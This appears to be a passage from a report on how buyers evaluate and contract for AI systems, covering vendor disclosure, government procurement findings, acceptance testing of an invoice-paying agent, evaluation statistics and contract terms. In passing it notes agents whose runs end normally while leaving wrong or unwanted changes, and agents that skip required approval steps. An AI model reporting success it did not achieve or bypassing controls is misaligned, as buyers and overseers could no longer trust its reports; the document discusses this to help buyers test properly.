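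The numbers vendors did give were hard to use. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without giving the test questions, the configuration or the date. Another, asked about performance, claimed a 70% to 90% reduction in the time it takes to write a report, a business outcome that doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. This may be reasonable, since developers can train on public tests, but a city cannot compare vendors' scores if each vendor uses its own undisclosed test. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) raises the same problem with the benchmark results that model providers supply to financial firms. It proposes scoring all models on the same set of business areas, as a first filter before a firm runs its own tests. Its rankings varied substantially by area, so a model's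 overall rank would be a poor guide for a firm with a single use in mind.

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about competitors reading their answers. One described its methods as "our edge". Public records laws can force agencies to release documents, and the coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms. Other vendors had built their products on another company's model and had no access to its training data or inner workings. The registry also serves as a marketplace, so some vendors treated the form as an advertisement, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. The coalition mainly checks whether forms are complete, not whether the answers are accurate, so a promotional answer can pass its review.

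These reasons explain the missing training data better than the missing test results. A vendor that rents its model can still test the finished product, and a score reveals little about the vendor's methods. But the vendor could lose sales by publishing a mediocre score while its competitors leave the question blank.

Agencies don't always want the details or know how to use them. One finance specialist cared only about how a product would solve the problem. A privacy specialist interviewed for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* said her department asked vendors for R-squared, a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes a model explains, but did not know what value would be good enough.

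Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works better for starting a dialogue than for assessing quality. An agency can follow up a vague answer with a more precise question. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", for example, the agency can ask what the reviewers do. One agency got an imperfect but useful answer because the vendor trusted that the question was not a trap. The researchers recommend combining the form with audits, pilots or system tests, and they advise the coalition not to certify quality based on the form alone.

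Talking with a vendor gives a buyer little power unless the buyer can refuse to purchase. One of the seven cities required an AI review before any purchase, and its policy did not allow vendors to withhold basic performance information as "proprietary". When a vendor tried to withhold it, the IT director refused to buy. Reviewers in some other cities could not block a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendors had not met the city's standards.

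The FactSheet results may overstate how much vendors across the market disclose, because these vendors had chosen to take part in a disclosure initiative. The scores also measure only what vendors wrote, so a vendor with an excellent product could have scored poorly by leaving the performance question blank.

### Too few experts and no shared record

A vendor's full answer is of little use to a buyer who has nobody to assess it. GAO interviewed officials at GSA and at the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA). It also studied 13 AI acquisitions, none of them at Commerce, and analysed 44 related contracts and agreements. GAO chose these cases for their variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common each problem is across the government.

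Officials at all five agencies said they had too little access to technical experts such as data scientists. VA staff buying a system to help assess benefits claims, for example, struggled to set good criteria for choosing a vendor.

All five agencies also found it hard to decide how to test AI, both before and after awarding a contract. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said well-defined universal tests do not yet exist because AI services are so varied and complex. White House guidance from April 2025 says agencies' own test data should resemble the data the system will handle in use and should not be accessible to the vendor.

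The choice of contract can make testing harder. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities plan for natural disasters. It used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, but under that contract it could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the tool.

Maven, a Defense Department programme that uses AI to find potential targets in images, began without well-defined requirements, and officials found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. Officials later awarded small contracts to several vendors so they could test the products before making larger commitments. Paying for several trials costs more at the outset, but it let the department compare products before depending on one.

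VA had a vendor develop a tool, the SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine, to search veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts so that crisis responders could be alerted. In January 2023 VA retired the tool before it went into production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. VA was right to compare it with its existing tools, since a new tool can detect many at-risk veterans and still add little if those already detect the same ones. But officials did not document the lessons, even though VA has several other AI acquisitions for suicide prevention.

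FEMA similarly lost useful knowledge about a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images. Its staff found that the model struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues. FEMA then continued with the vendor for another 12 months. Officials reported in February 2026 that the agency had retired the system.

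None of the four agencies whose acquisitions GAO studied had a policy requiring staff to record what they learned. GAO recommended that the agencies collect these lessons and submit them to a shared repository, and all four agreed. The repository could help future buyers considerably, because vendors have little reason to publicise customers who tried a product and gave it up.

### What a buyer can correct without access to the model

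Even a buyer with enough experts usually cannot change the vendor's model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at colleges that use early warning systems, which predict which students are unlikely to finish their programmes so that advisers can offer help. The researchers could not experiment on a vendor's system, so they built a replica using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario and treated it as if they could not look inside or retrain it. They tried six methods for reducing differences between groups of students and measured the results on 42,138 records they kept out of training.

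Before these corrections, the replica predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students. It wrongly predicted success for 56% of the international students who did not succeed, compared with 44% of the domestic students who did not. These errors matter most to the college because advisers would not contact those students.

Some of the methods changed almost nothing. Two treated the smaller group as disadvantaged and therefore favoured international students, for whom the model already predicted success more often. With one, the share of unsuccessful international students that the system missed rose from 56% to 77%. When the researchers set the other method to favour domestic students instead, the gap in predicted success fell from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, but the share of unsuccessful domestic students that the system missed rose from 44% to 50%.

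Another method made the groups' rates of predicted success nearly equal by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. A further method almost eliminated the difference between men and women in how often the system correctly identified successful students. It predicted success for nearly everyone, so the share of unsuccessful students it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. An administrator whose dashboard showed only the gap for successful students would have seen an improvement, which McConvey and colleagues call "fairness theatre".

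The college could therefore change which students its advisers contacted, but not how the model scored them. It could still measure the model's errors, because that required only the scores, the students' groups and a record of who had succeeded. Lack of access to the model thus hinders fixing errors more than measuring them. The wholesaler could also count the agent's wrong payments by supplier and have a clerk handle invoices from the suppliers with the most wrong payments, but it would need the vendor to improve how the agent reads those invoices.

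The study covers one college, and the replica's predictions may differ from those of the system the college uses. McConvey and colleagues expect the constraints on buyers, but not the exact error rates, to apply elsewhere. Even with full access, a college would face trade-offs, because no method can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once when groups succeed at different rates. The researchers tested only corrections made from outside the model, so their results do not show how much better a college could do by retraining it.

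### What private companies do before buying

There is much less evidence on private buyers. The best comes from US hospitals, most of which are private. Among hospitals that used machine learning, Huang and colleagues found that the share that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that did so for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. Healthcare Dive reported higher figures for 2024, 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, based on a report from the US government's health technology office (ASTP, 2025). According to that report, fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models than evaluated any, which probably explains much of the difference.

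These figures come from the hospitals themselves and do not show how thorough the evaluations were. One hospital may have compared predictions with outcomes for thousands of patients, while another may have only read the vendor's summary. The figures also do not show whether a hospital evaluated a model before or after buying it.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that outside suppliers provided a third of financial firms' AI applications. According to the trade association techUK, 46% of firms in the same survey only partly understood the AI they used, and this problem was particularly serious with outside suppliers' products. The Bank and its fellow regulator don't sell AI products, so their survey is more credible than most. However, a firm can test a product well without understanding how it works, so the 46% figure is weak evidence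 about testing.

Many of the available figures on business in general come from companies with a financial interest in the results. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) notes that the two most-cited surveys of enterprise AI come from the venture capital firms Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. It also uses a survey by McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI. Some samples are also small. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives, and even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

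Despite Andreessen Horowitz's conflict of interest, its adoption rates for OpenAI and Anthropic were consistent with those from an independent panel of roughly 1,000 companies. Outsiders can check adoption against payment records, but careful testing often leaves no such records, and few executives would tell a surveyor that they had skipped it. None of these figures measures how many companies tested a product on their own cases before signing.

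### Why buyers fall back on certificates

A buyer that cannot judge an AI system's performance can still ask for a certificate. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often rely on SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's controls over security and related matters, or on certification to ISO management standards. Certificates are appealing because a specialist has already done the checking, the buyer can compare vendors quickly, and an official can point to the certificate if something later goes wrong. The researchers found no comparable certification of how a model behaves or whether it suits a particular use.

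The type of purchase can push buyers further in this direction. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, a guide for public buyers, includes accuracy, reliability and known failure modes among the criteria for an open tender. For small purchases and purchases under a framework agreement with pre-approved suppliers, it recommends concentrating on standard compliance and security documents, commitments on uptime and support, and clear costs. This shorter list makes sense for a cheap tool that drafts meeting invitations, but less so for an equally cheap one that helps decide who receives a benefit.

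Security documents and uptime commitments don't measure the quality of the output. The wholesaler's vendor could protect bank details perfectly and still send money to the wrong supplier. A promise of 99.9% uptime limits the agent's downtime to about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, but an agent that pays the same invoice twice still counts as available. An ISO certificate for managing AI covers the vendor's procedures, not the agent's error rate on the wholesaler's invoices.

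Framework agreements could also include performance evidence. *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* describes an NHS workshop whose participants suggested that frameworks store vendors' clinical evidence alongside their compliance documents and specify key performance indicators. A small hospital could then see a product's test results without running its own tender. But the results would still come from the vendor unless the framework's operator paid someone else to run the tests.

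## Testing a system before buying it

The wholesaler can test a system itself instead of relying on the vendor's evidence, because it has thousands of its own invoices and clerks who know how to pay them. It can hold an acceptance test, in which the system must meet previously agreed criteria before the wholesaler accepts or pays for it. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), issued by the director of the White House budget office, told US federal agencies to test proposed systems, as far as practicable, before choosing one.

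Buyers usually have to build their own test set, because a ready-made one is rarely a good substitute. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot, run from Singapore, that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. One lesson in the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) is not to expect test data to be fit for purpose.

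### Choosing the cases

The main sample should be random. The wholesaler could number last quarter's 30,000 invoices, draw 200 by computer and have a clerk work out the right payment for each one from the purchase order and the delivery record. The clerk should not copy the payments the company made at the time, since some of them were wrong. A second clerk should repeat part of the work without seeing the first clerk's answers, because even published answer keys can contain many errors. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of simulated customer-service requests that many developers use to test agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that later researchers found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Agents scored significantly higher after those tasks were removed.

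A random sample contains few of the invoices that could do the most damage. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 invoices each month include a notice that the supplier has changed its bank account, a common pretext for fraud. A random sample of 200 will include two of these on average, and about 13% of samples will include none. The wholesaler therefore needs a second set, such as all 300 bank-change invoices from the past three months. It should report the two sets separately, because the error rate for the combined 500 would not be a fair estimate of the error rate across all invoices.

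Clerks can also write cases they expect to cause trouble. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, advises buyers to use their own examples and try to make the system fail. For the invoice agent, that might mean resubmitting a paid invoice under a new number, or sending one with an account number full of zeros, which the models in *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* sometimes read as the letter O. Varying the wording of instructions is also worthwhile. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that most models coped well with simulated tool failures, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning.

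Working out the right answers for all 500 invoices takes about 42 hours at five minutes each. But an agent that is 91% accurate instead of 95% makes 400 more wrong payments a month, and correcting those takes 100 hours a month if each takes 15 minutes.

### Fixing the scoring rule and the pass mark

Before anyone runs the agent, the two sides should write down what counts as a success. For the wholesaler, it might be one payment of the right amount to the right account, with any approval that company policy requires. The rule also has to cover invoices that the agent refers to a clerk. If the agent pays 160 of 200 invoices correctly, pays 6 incorrectly and refers 34, its accuracy is 96% of the invoices it paid or 80% of all the invoices. Both figures are useful, but before it sees the results, the wholesaler should choose which one has to meet the pass mark.

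The scorer should check the payment records, not the agent's report of what it did, because most of the failed runs that Li and colleagues examined had ended normally. In 43% of them the agent had left an unwanted change, so the scorer also has to look for payments that should not exist. An agent can also skip a control and still leave a correct record. Yao and colleagues point out that it could process the right return without first getting the customer's confirmation. *BizAgentBench* (2026) deals with this by scoring the goal, the required process and the protection of other data separately, and a run succeeds only if it passes all three.

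Manufacturers have long used a simple form of pass mark for deliveries of parts. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes it as a number of items to inspect and a maximum number of defects. Two such plans for the invoice agent look like this:

| Plan | Chance that a 95% accurate agent passes | Chance that a 90% accurate agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 invoices, at most 5 wrong | 96% | 62% |
| 200 invoices, at most 15 wrong | 96% | 14% |

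The vendor runs the same small risk of an unfair failure under both plans, but the larger one protects the wholesaler far better. Retests weaken that protection. If the vendor of a 90% accurate agent may try three times, with new invoices each time, its chance of passing at least once rises from 14% to 37%. The agreement should therefore limit the number of attempts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs and keeping the measures separate so that a good score on one cannot offset a bad score on another.

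### Running the test

The vendor should not see the cases in advance, for the same reasons that Vals AI withheld its questions. Keeping the cases secret is harder when the agent runs on the vendor's servers, because the invoices have to pass through them. The wholesaler can send the 200 test invoices in a batch of 2,000, so the vendor doesn't know which ones count, and keep the answers to itself. It can give the vendor a separate practice set for connecting the software. Once the vendor has seen which invoices its agent got wrong, the wholesaler should not reuse those invoices in a retest.

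The wholesaler has to test the same configuration it will pay for. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering, and higher settings cost more. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, GPT-6 Sol completed 29.87% of tasks at low effort and 45.45% at maximum effort. The harness can matter as much. In *Era by Eon* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 24 computable questions correctly in a harness that let it run code and 8 in one that did not. The wholesaler should record the model version, effort setting and connected tools, and ask the vendor to confirm that the quoted price covers all of them. Open Contracting Partnership advises public buyers to get separate charges for the pilot and for production, and the wholesaler can ask at the same time whether the settings differ.

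The agent should also work with a copy of the wholesaler's real supplier records, including duplicate entries and outdated addresses. Vought recommends that demonstrations closely match the environment in which the system will run, including the agency's network characteristics.

### What the results can show

Suppose the agent pays 46 of 50 invoices correctly, or 92%. A different 50 would have given a slightly different figure, so the wholesaler needs a range. A 95% confidence interval is one such range, calculated by a method that would capture the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated tests.

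The textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the share correct and n is the number of cases, works badly for small samples and high scores. If the agent got all 50 right, the formula would give a range from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of approximation for fewer than a few hundred cases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results:

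(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The formula finds every possible true accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, calculating the standard error from that true accuracy instead of the observed score. The choice of formula can noticeably change the interval. For a score of 88% on 30 cases, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a textbook interval of 76.3% to 99.6% and a Wilson interval of 71.9% to 95.5%.

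For 46 of 50, the Wilson formula becomes (0.92 + 0.038 ± 0.084)/1.077, or about 81% to 97%. The vendor's claim of 95% is inside this range, but so is 82%, so the test neither refutes the claim nor confirms it. If the agent gets 182 of 200 right, the score is similar, at 91%, but the interval narrows to about 86% to 94%. The wholesaler can then reject the 95% claim for its own invoices, though the claim may still be true of the vendor's test invoices.

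Proving a claim is much harder than failing to refute it. For the whole interval to lie above 95%, the agent could make at most three errors in 200, and an agent that was exactly 95% accurate would make so few errors only about once in a hundred tests. A vendor would be right to refuse such a condition, so the limit of 15 errors is a compromise.

The wholesaler needs a different calculation for the 300 bank-change invoices, because it hopes to see no failures. If the agent fails on a share p of such invoices, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the agent handles all 300 invoices correctly, its failure rate is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence. At 100 bank changes a month, that could still mean one payment a month to the wrong account. To lower that limit to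 0.1%, the wholesaler would need 3,000 such invoices, which would take two and a half years to collect. It would do better to have a clerk telephone every supplier that reports a new account.

An agent that falls short of the vendor's claim may still be worth buying if it does as well as the clerks. The wholesaler can have clerks process the same 200 invoices under normal conditions and score both sets of payments the same way. Suppose the clerks get 188 right and the agent gets 182, with the agent alone wrong on 14 invoices and the clerks alone wrong on 8. Only those 22 invoices help show which is more accurate, and the gap could easily be luck. If both were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The agent would have failed to reach 95% without being clearly worse than the people it would replace, and the decision would depend on price and on which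 errors each makes.

### Scoring by people and by model judges

Software can score payments by comparing them with the answer key, but it can't easily score text, such as the agent's note explaining why it held an invoice. People who know the work are the best scorers of text. They should not know whether the agent or a clerk wrote each note, and two of them should score some of the same notes so that the wholesaler can see how often they disagree.

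Because that takes time, many testers use a model judge, an AI model that scores the outputs of an AI system. AI Verify Foundation recommends doing so with "skill and caution". Suppose a judge passes 95% of the right notes but also 20% of the wrong ones. If 91% of the notes are right, the judge will pass 0.91 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.20 = 88.25% of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recover the true figure with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

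true accuracy = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge passes, here 0.95, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 0.80. The correction gives (0.8825 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.6825/0.75 = 0.91.

The uncorrected score can err in either direction. This judge understates accuracy above 80% and overstates accuracy below it, so an agent that writes 60% of its notes correctly would score 65%. A buyer that compares two vendors on uncorrected scores will therefore see a smaller gap than the real one.

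To use the correction, the wholesaler has to measure the judge's error rates on notes that clerks have also scored, which adds uncertainty. Say the judge scores 2,000 notes and the clerks score 200 others, of which 182 are right. The corrected accuracy then has a margin of about ±4.8 percentage points, while the clerks' 200 scores alone would give a margin of about ±4.0 points. This judge makes too many mistakes for the correction to help. Lee and colleagues likewise find that correcting a judge's scores gives a more precise estimate than human scoring alone only for some combinations of error rates and true accuracy.

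Another method makes better use of the same data by starting from the clerks' score and adjusting it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's scores on the two sets of notes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a version that sets the multiple to minimise the uncertainty, which in this example would reduce the margin to about ±3.1 points. However, the method also assumes that the notes the clerks score are like the rest. Lee and colleagues show that such methods can give wrong results when this is not true, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction still works with a different mix of right and wrong notes as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

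Those rates may well change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge passes right and wrong answers at similar rates. If a judge passes 60% of right notes and 50% of wrong ones, a one-point change in the share of notes it passes moves the corrected figure by ten points. Even an accurate judge needs checking. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers then applied those rates to 65,704 pairs, assuming they were constant. A wholesaler comparing two vendors should measure the judge's errors separately for each, since one agent's wrong notes may be more persuasive than the other's.

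### Why agents need repeated runs

An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task will complete it eight times in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸), if the runs are independent. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, the tester runs each task at least k times and calculates the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For example, if the agent pays an invoice correctly in nine of ten runs, the score for k = 8 is 20%, because only 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight leave out the failed run. The agent may pay another invoice correctly in all ten runs and score 100%, even though its chance of success on each run is also 90%. Over many such invoices, the scores average about 43%.

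The chance that a system succeeds on every attempt has to be calculated task by task, because tasks differ in difficulty. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, it completed about 61% of retail requests on one attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every request had been equally hard, it would have completed only 2% on all eight. Newer models show the same pattern on harder tasks. In *BizAgentBench*, a test of long business tasks, GPT-6 Sol's success rate fell from 61.3% on one run to 40.0% on all three runs. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have fallen to 23%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* ran 15 models five times on each task and found that two years of releases had improved accuracy considerably but overall reliability only a little.

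Two agents with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to a buyer. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of single runs and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%. But across 20 runs of each of 507 workflows, GPT-6 Astra completed 231 workflows every time and 147 never, while Kimi-K3 completed 68 every time and 31 never. A company using GPT-6 Astra could learn which kinds of request the agent cannot handle and give those to staff. Kimi-K3's failures are much harder to avoid this way, though a second attempt would often succeed if the company had a way to detect that the first had failed.

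The single-run score still matters most for the wholesaler's overall error rate, because the agent pays each invoice once. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) also treats single-attempt success as a central measure of practical performance. Repeated runs show whether errors come from particular invoices or from chance. If the agent always fails on one supplier's layout, the vendor can fix the problem or a clerk can take over that supplier's invoices. If it fails on one run in ten whatever the invoice looks like, every payment needs some kind of check.

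Running each task many times does not make up for testing too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu express the variance of an average score as (τ² + q/N)/M, where M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, τ² is the variation in difficulty between tasks and q is the average variation between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the q/N term. In their simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. A tester who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have calculated 2.5 points and been far too confident in the average score.

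The same problem arises if 60 of the 200 invoices come from one supplier and share a layout, because the agent will tend to get all 60 right or all 60 wrong. The Wilson interval will then be too narrow. A sensible plan for the wholesaler is to run all 200 invoices once, repeat about 30 of them eight times, and check how many suppliers the sample covers.

Buyers should be especially wary of small differences between vendors. In the first round of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, Gemini 3.8 Flash led Claude Opus 5 by five tasks out of 555. The researchers ran two more rounds to see whether the order would last. A buyer who sees a gap of one percentage point between two products should also repeat the test, or choose on price.

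### Weighting errors by cost

Accuracy counts every wrong invoice equally, but some errors cost much more than others. Suppose two agents cost the same and each process 10,000 invoices a month. A payment sent to the wrong account or made twice costs the wholesaler $400 on average, while a minor error such as a wrong date costs $5 to correct.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices processed correctly | 97% | 95% |
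| Serious errors a month | 60 | 10 |
| Minor errors a month | 240 | 490 |
| Cost of errors a month | $25,200 | $6,450 |

Agent A is more accurate, but its errors cost $18,750 more a month. The $400 cost of a serious error is an estimate, but Agent B remains cheaper as long as that cost is above $25.

The random sample of 200 invoices would not reveal this difference. On average, Agent A would make 1.2 serious errors in the sample and Agent B would make 0.2, so both could easily make none. This is the main reason to assemble a separate set of invoices on which expensive errors are likely.

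Some benchmarks already give extra weight to expensive errors. One task in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) is to build software that reviews supplier invoices and flags the ones a person should check. Correct flagging decisions overall count for 30% of the score. Recall, the share of faulty invoices that the software flags, counts for another 30% because missed faults are the costly error in accounts payable. Fixed weights like these can rank products, but the wholesaler can go further and weight errors by its own costs.

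Those costs also determine how readily the agent should flag invoices. The Open Contracting Partnership advises buyers to work out what recall and precision mean for their own operations. Precision is the share of flagged invoices that are faulty, and it usually falls as an agent flags more. If checking an invoice costs $2.50 of a clerk's time and missing a serious fault costs $400, checking is worthwhile when the chance of such a fault exceeds about 0.6%. The wholesaler should therefore tolerate many false alarms, as long as its clerks can still examine them properly.

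Average cost is a poor guide to the risk of a very rare disaster. A single payment of $200,000 to a fraudster costs as much as 40,000 minor errors, and it may not occur in any test the buyer can afford. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves safety out of its overall score because an average can hide such events, and recommends treating it as a hard limit. The wholesaler could refuse to let the agent pay more than $10,000 without a person's approval, however well it did in the test. Whether an agent is reliable enough also depends on how much autonomy it gets. The same paper observes that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

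### Do pilots mislead?

A test on past invoices does not show how the clerks will work with the agent, so buyers often run a pilot on live work as well. Sceptics object that pilots make products look better than they are, because the buyer picks keen users, the vendor's staff are available to help, and the pilot lasts only a few weeks. The size of these effects is uncertain, but each could be large enough to change a decision.

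A pilot's results depend on which clerks take part. If the agent gets 9% of invoices wrong and enthusiastic clerks catch nine errors in ten, 90 wrong payments a month will get through. If the other clerks catch only six in ten, 360 will. The wholesaler should draw the pilot's clerks at random from everyone who will eventually use the agent and give them every invoice that arrives in their queue. The results should include clerks who stop using the agent. Random assignment would also let the wholesaler measure the clerks' productivity at the same time, although that needs its own design.

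Help from the vendor during a pilot is harder to spot. An engineer who corrects supplier records every evening may be doing what a good vendor does during set-up, but the contract price does not cover that service. If the agent appears to pay 91% of invoices correctly, but the engineer fixed four in every hundred without disclosing it, the agent's unaided rate is 87%. The wholesaler can require the vendor to log every intervention, and count each invoice fixed this way as a failure. It can also split the pilot into a set-up period, in which the vendor may change anything, and a scored period with a fixed configuration and only the support that ordinary customers receive.

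A short pilot can easily miss occasional problems. If a problem occurs at random in one month out of six, a one-month pilot has an 83% chance of missing it. A year-long pilot would catch most such problems, but the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. Replaying old work is cheaper. The wholesaler can feed the agent invoices from the past twelve months, including the year-end rush and the week when a large supplier changed its layout, together with the supplier records as they stood at the time. The live pilot should also cover at least one month-end.

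Replaying invoices cannot show how the clerks' checking will change over time. They may check the agent's work carefully for the first month and then, after hundreds of correct payments, start approving everything. Late in the pilot, the wholesaler can slip a few deliberately wrong payments into the queue, with a block that stops the money from leaving, and compare the share the clerks catch with the share they caught in the first week. It will have to repeat that check after launch, because the clerks may take longer than a few weeks to become careless.

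Pilots can also make a good product look worse than it is, because clerks need time to learn the software and the vendor may not have finished connecting it to the accounts. A vendor can fairly ask the wholesaler to leave the first two weeks out of the score, if both sides agree to this before the pilot starts.

The wholesaler can begin in shadow mode if a wrong payment would be too expensive. The agent prepares a payment for every new invoice, but the clerks make the real payments without seeing the agent's version. Vendor staff can't choose the invoices, no money is at risk, and the wholesaler can compare the agent directly with its present process. Shadow mode does not test how well clerks catch the agent's errors, so the wholesaler still needs a period in which clerks review the agent's payments before the money leaves.

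## Contract terms, payment by result and legal remedies

If the invoice agent passes the wholesaler's test, the result binds the vendor only as far as the contract refers to it. The salesperson's claim of 95% accuracy may not bind the vendor at all, because most commercial software contracts contain an entire-agreement clause, under which the written terms replace anything the two sides said or sent each other beforehand.

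### Turning a claim into contract terms

The wholesaler can attach its acceptance test to the contract and make the first payment depend on the agent passing it. The attachment should set out the rules of the test and what happens if the agent fails, such as one retest on new invoices, then a refund if it fails again.

An acceptance test measures performance only once, so the contract also needs a service level, a standard the vendor has to meet for as long as the wholesaler pays. Vendors readily offer service levels for uptime, but one for output quality takes more work because someone has to establish the right answers every month. Suppose a clerk checks 200 random payments a month, which takes about 17 hours, and the agent misses the service level if it got more than 15 wrong. An agent with a true accuracy of 95% still has about a 40% chance of missing at least once in a year. If penalties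 start only after two misses in a row, its chance of triggering one in a year is about 2%, while a 90% accurate agent has a 74% chance of missing in both of the first two months.

A vendor that misses a service level usually owes a service credit, which is a discount on a later bill. If the wholesaler pays $6,000 a month, a 10% credit is worth $600, but Agent A's errors in the earlier cost comparison came to $25,200 a month. The wholesaler therefore needs more than credits. It can negotiate the right to suspend the agent, to leave without a fee after repeated misses, and to be compensated for specified losses such as payments to the wrong account.

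All of these terms are written for an agent that stays the same. The contract can fix the model version, but the vendor can't keep a rented model running after its developer retires it. Notice of the retirement helps, but as Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, it does not show whether the replacement can do the buyer's work. The wholesaler needs a period in which both models are available, so it can run the same invoices through each and compare errors, speed and cost. It also needs the right to reject the new model and recover any prepaid fees.

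To prove that the agent missed its target, the wholesaler needs records that the vendor holds. The contract should give the wholesaler a log for each payment that shows the model version, the documents the agent retrieved, the tools it used and any approval by a clerk. An audit right also lets the wholesaler, or an auditor it appoints, inspect the vendor's test results and change records. The vendor can fairly demand confidentiality in return.

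The exit terms determine whether a threat to leave is credible. The wholesaler should be able to export its supplier records and payment history in a format another product can read, and to have its data deleted, including any copies in a model the vendor customised for it. Good exit terms are of little use if the clerks who paid the invoices have left and nobody else knows how to do the work.

### What standard terms offer instead

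The large AI providers' published terms contain few of these protections. Under its 2025 commercial terms, Anthropic supplied its service and outputs "as is" and told customers to check factual statements before relying on them. OpenAI's business terms that year made customers responsible for evaluating whether output was accurate and suitable. Both companies generally limited their liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Microsoft promised 99.9% availability for its Azure OpenAI service, with credits for downtime, but did not promise any particular quality of answer.

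Providers have a reasonable case for such terms. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model does not know whether a customer will use it to write birthday cards or pay suppliers, and it may earn a few cents on a task that could lose the customer thousands of dollars. The case is weaker for the wholesaler's vendor, which chose the task and advertised a result. But that vendor can recover little from the model's developer, so it has a strong incentive to impose similar limits on its own customers. At $6,000 a month, a cap of twelve months' fees would be $72,000, about a third of a single $200,000 payment to a fraudster.

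Some terms also restrict what a buyer may publish. Oracle's database licences have long barred customers from disclosing benchmark results without the company's consent. Amazon Web Services lets customers publish benchmarks if they include everything needed to repeat them, and in exchange it may benchmark the customers' own products. Restrictions on publication still let the wholesaler test a product for its own use, but they keep the next buyer from learning the result.

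### The US government's AI clause

A buyer with enough purchasing power can replace the vendor's terms with its own. GSA, the US agency that buys for other agencies, did so in 2026 with a standard clause for AI contracts. The final version overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept with a click, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

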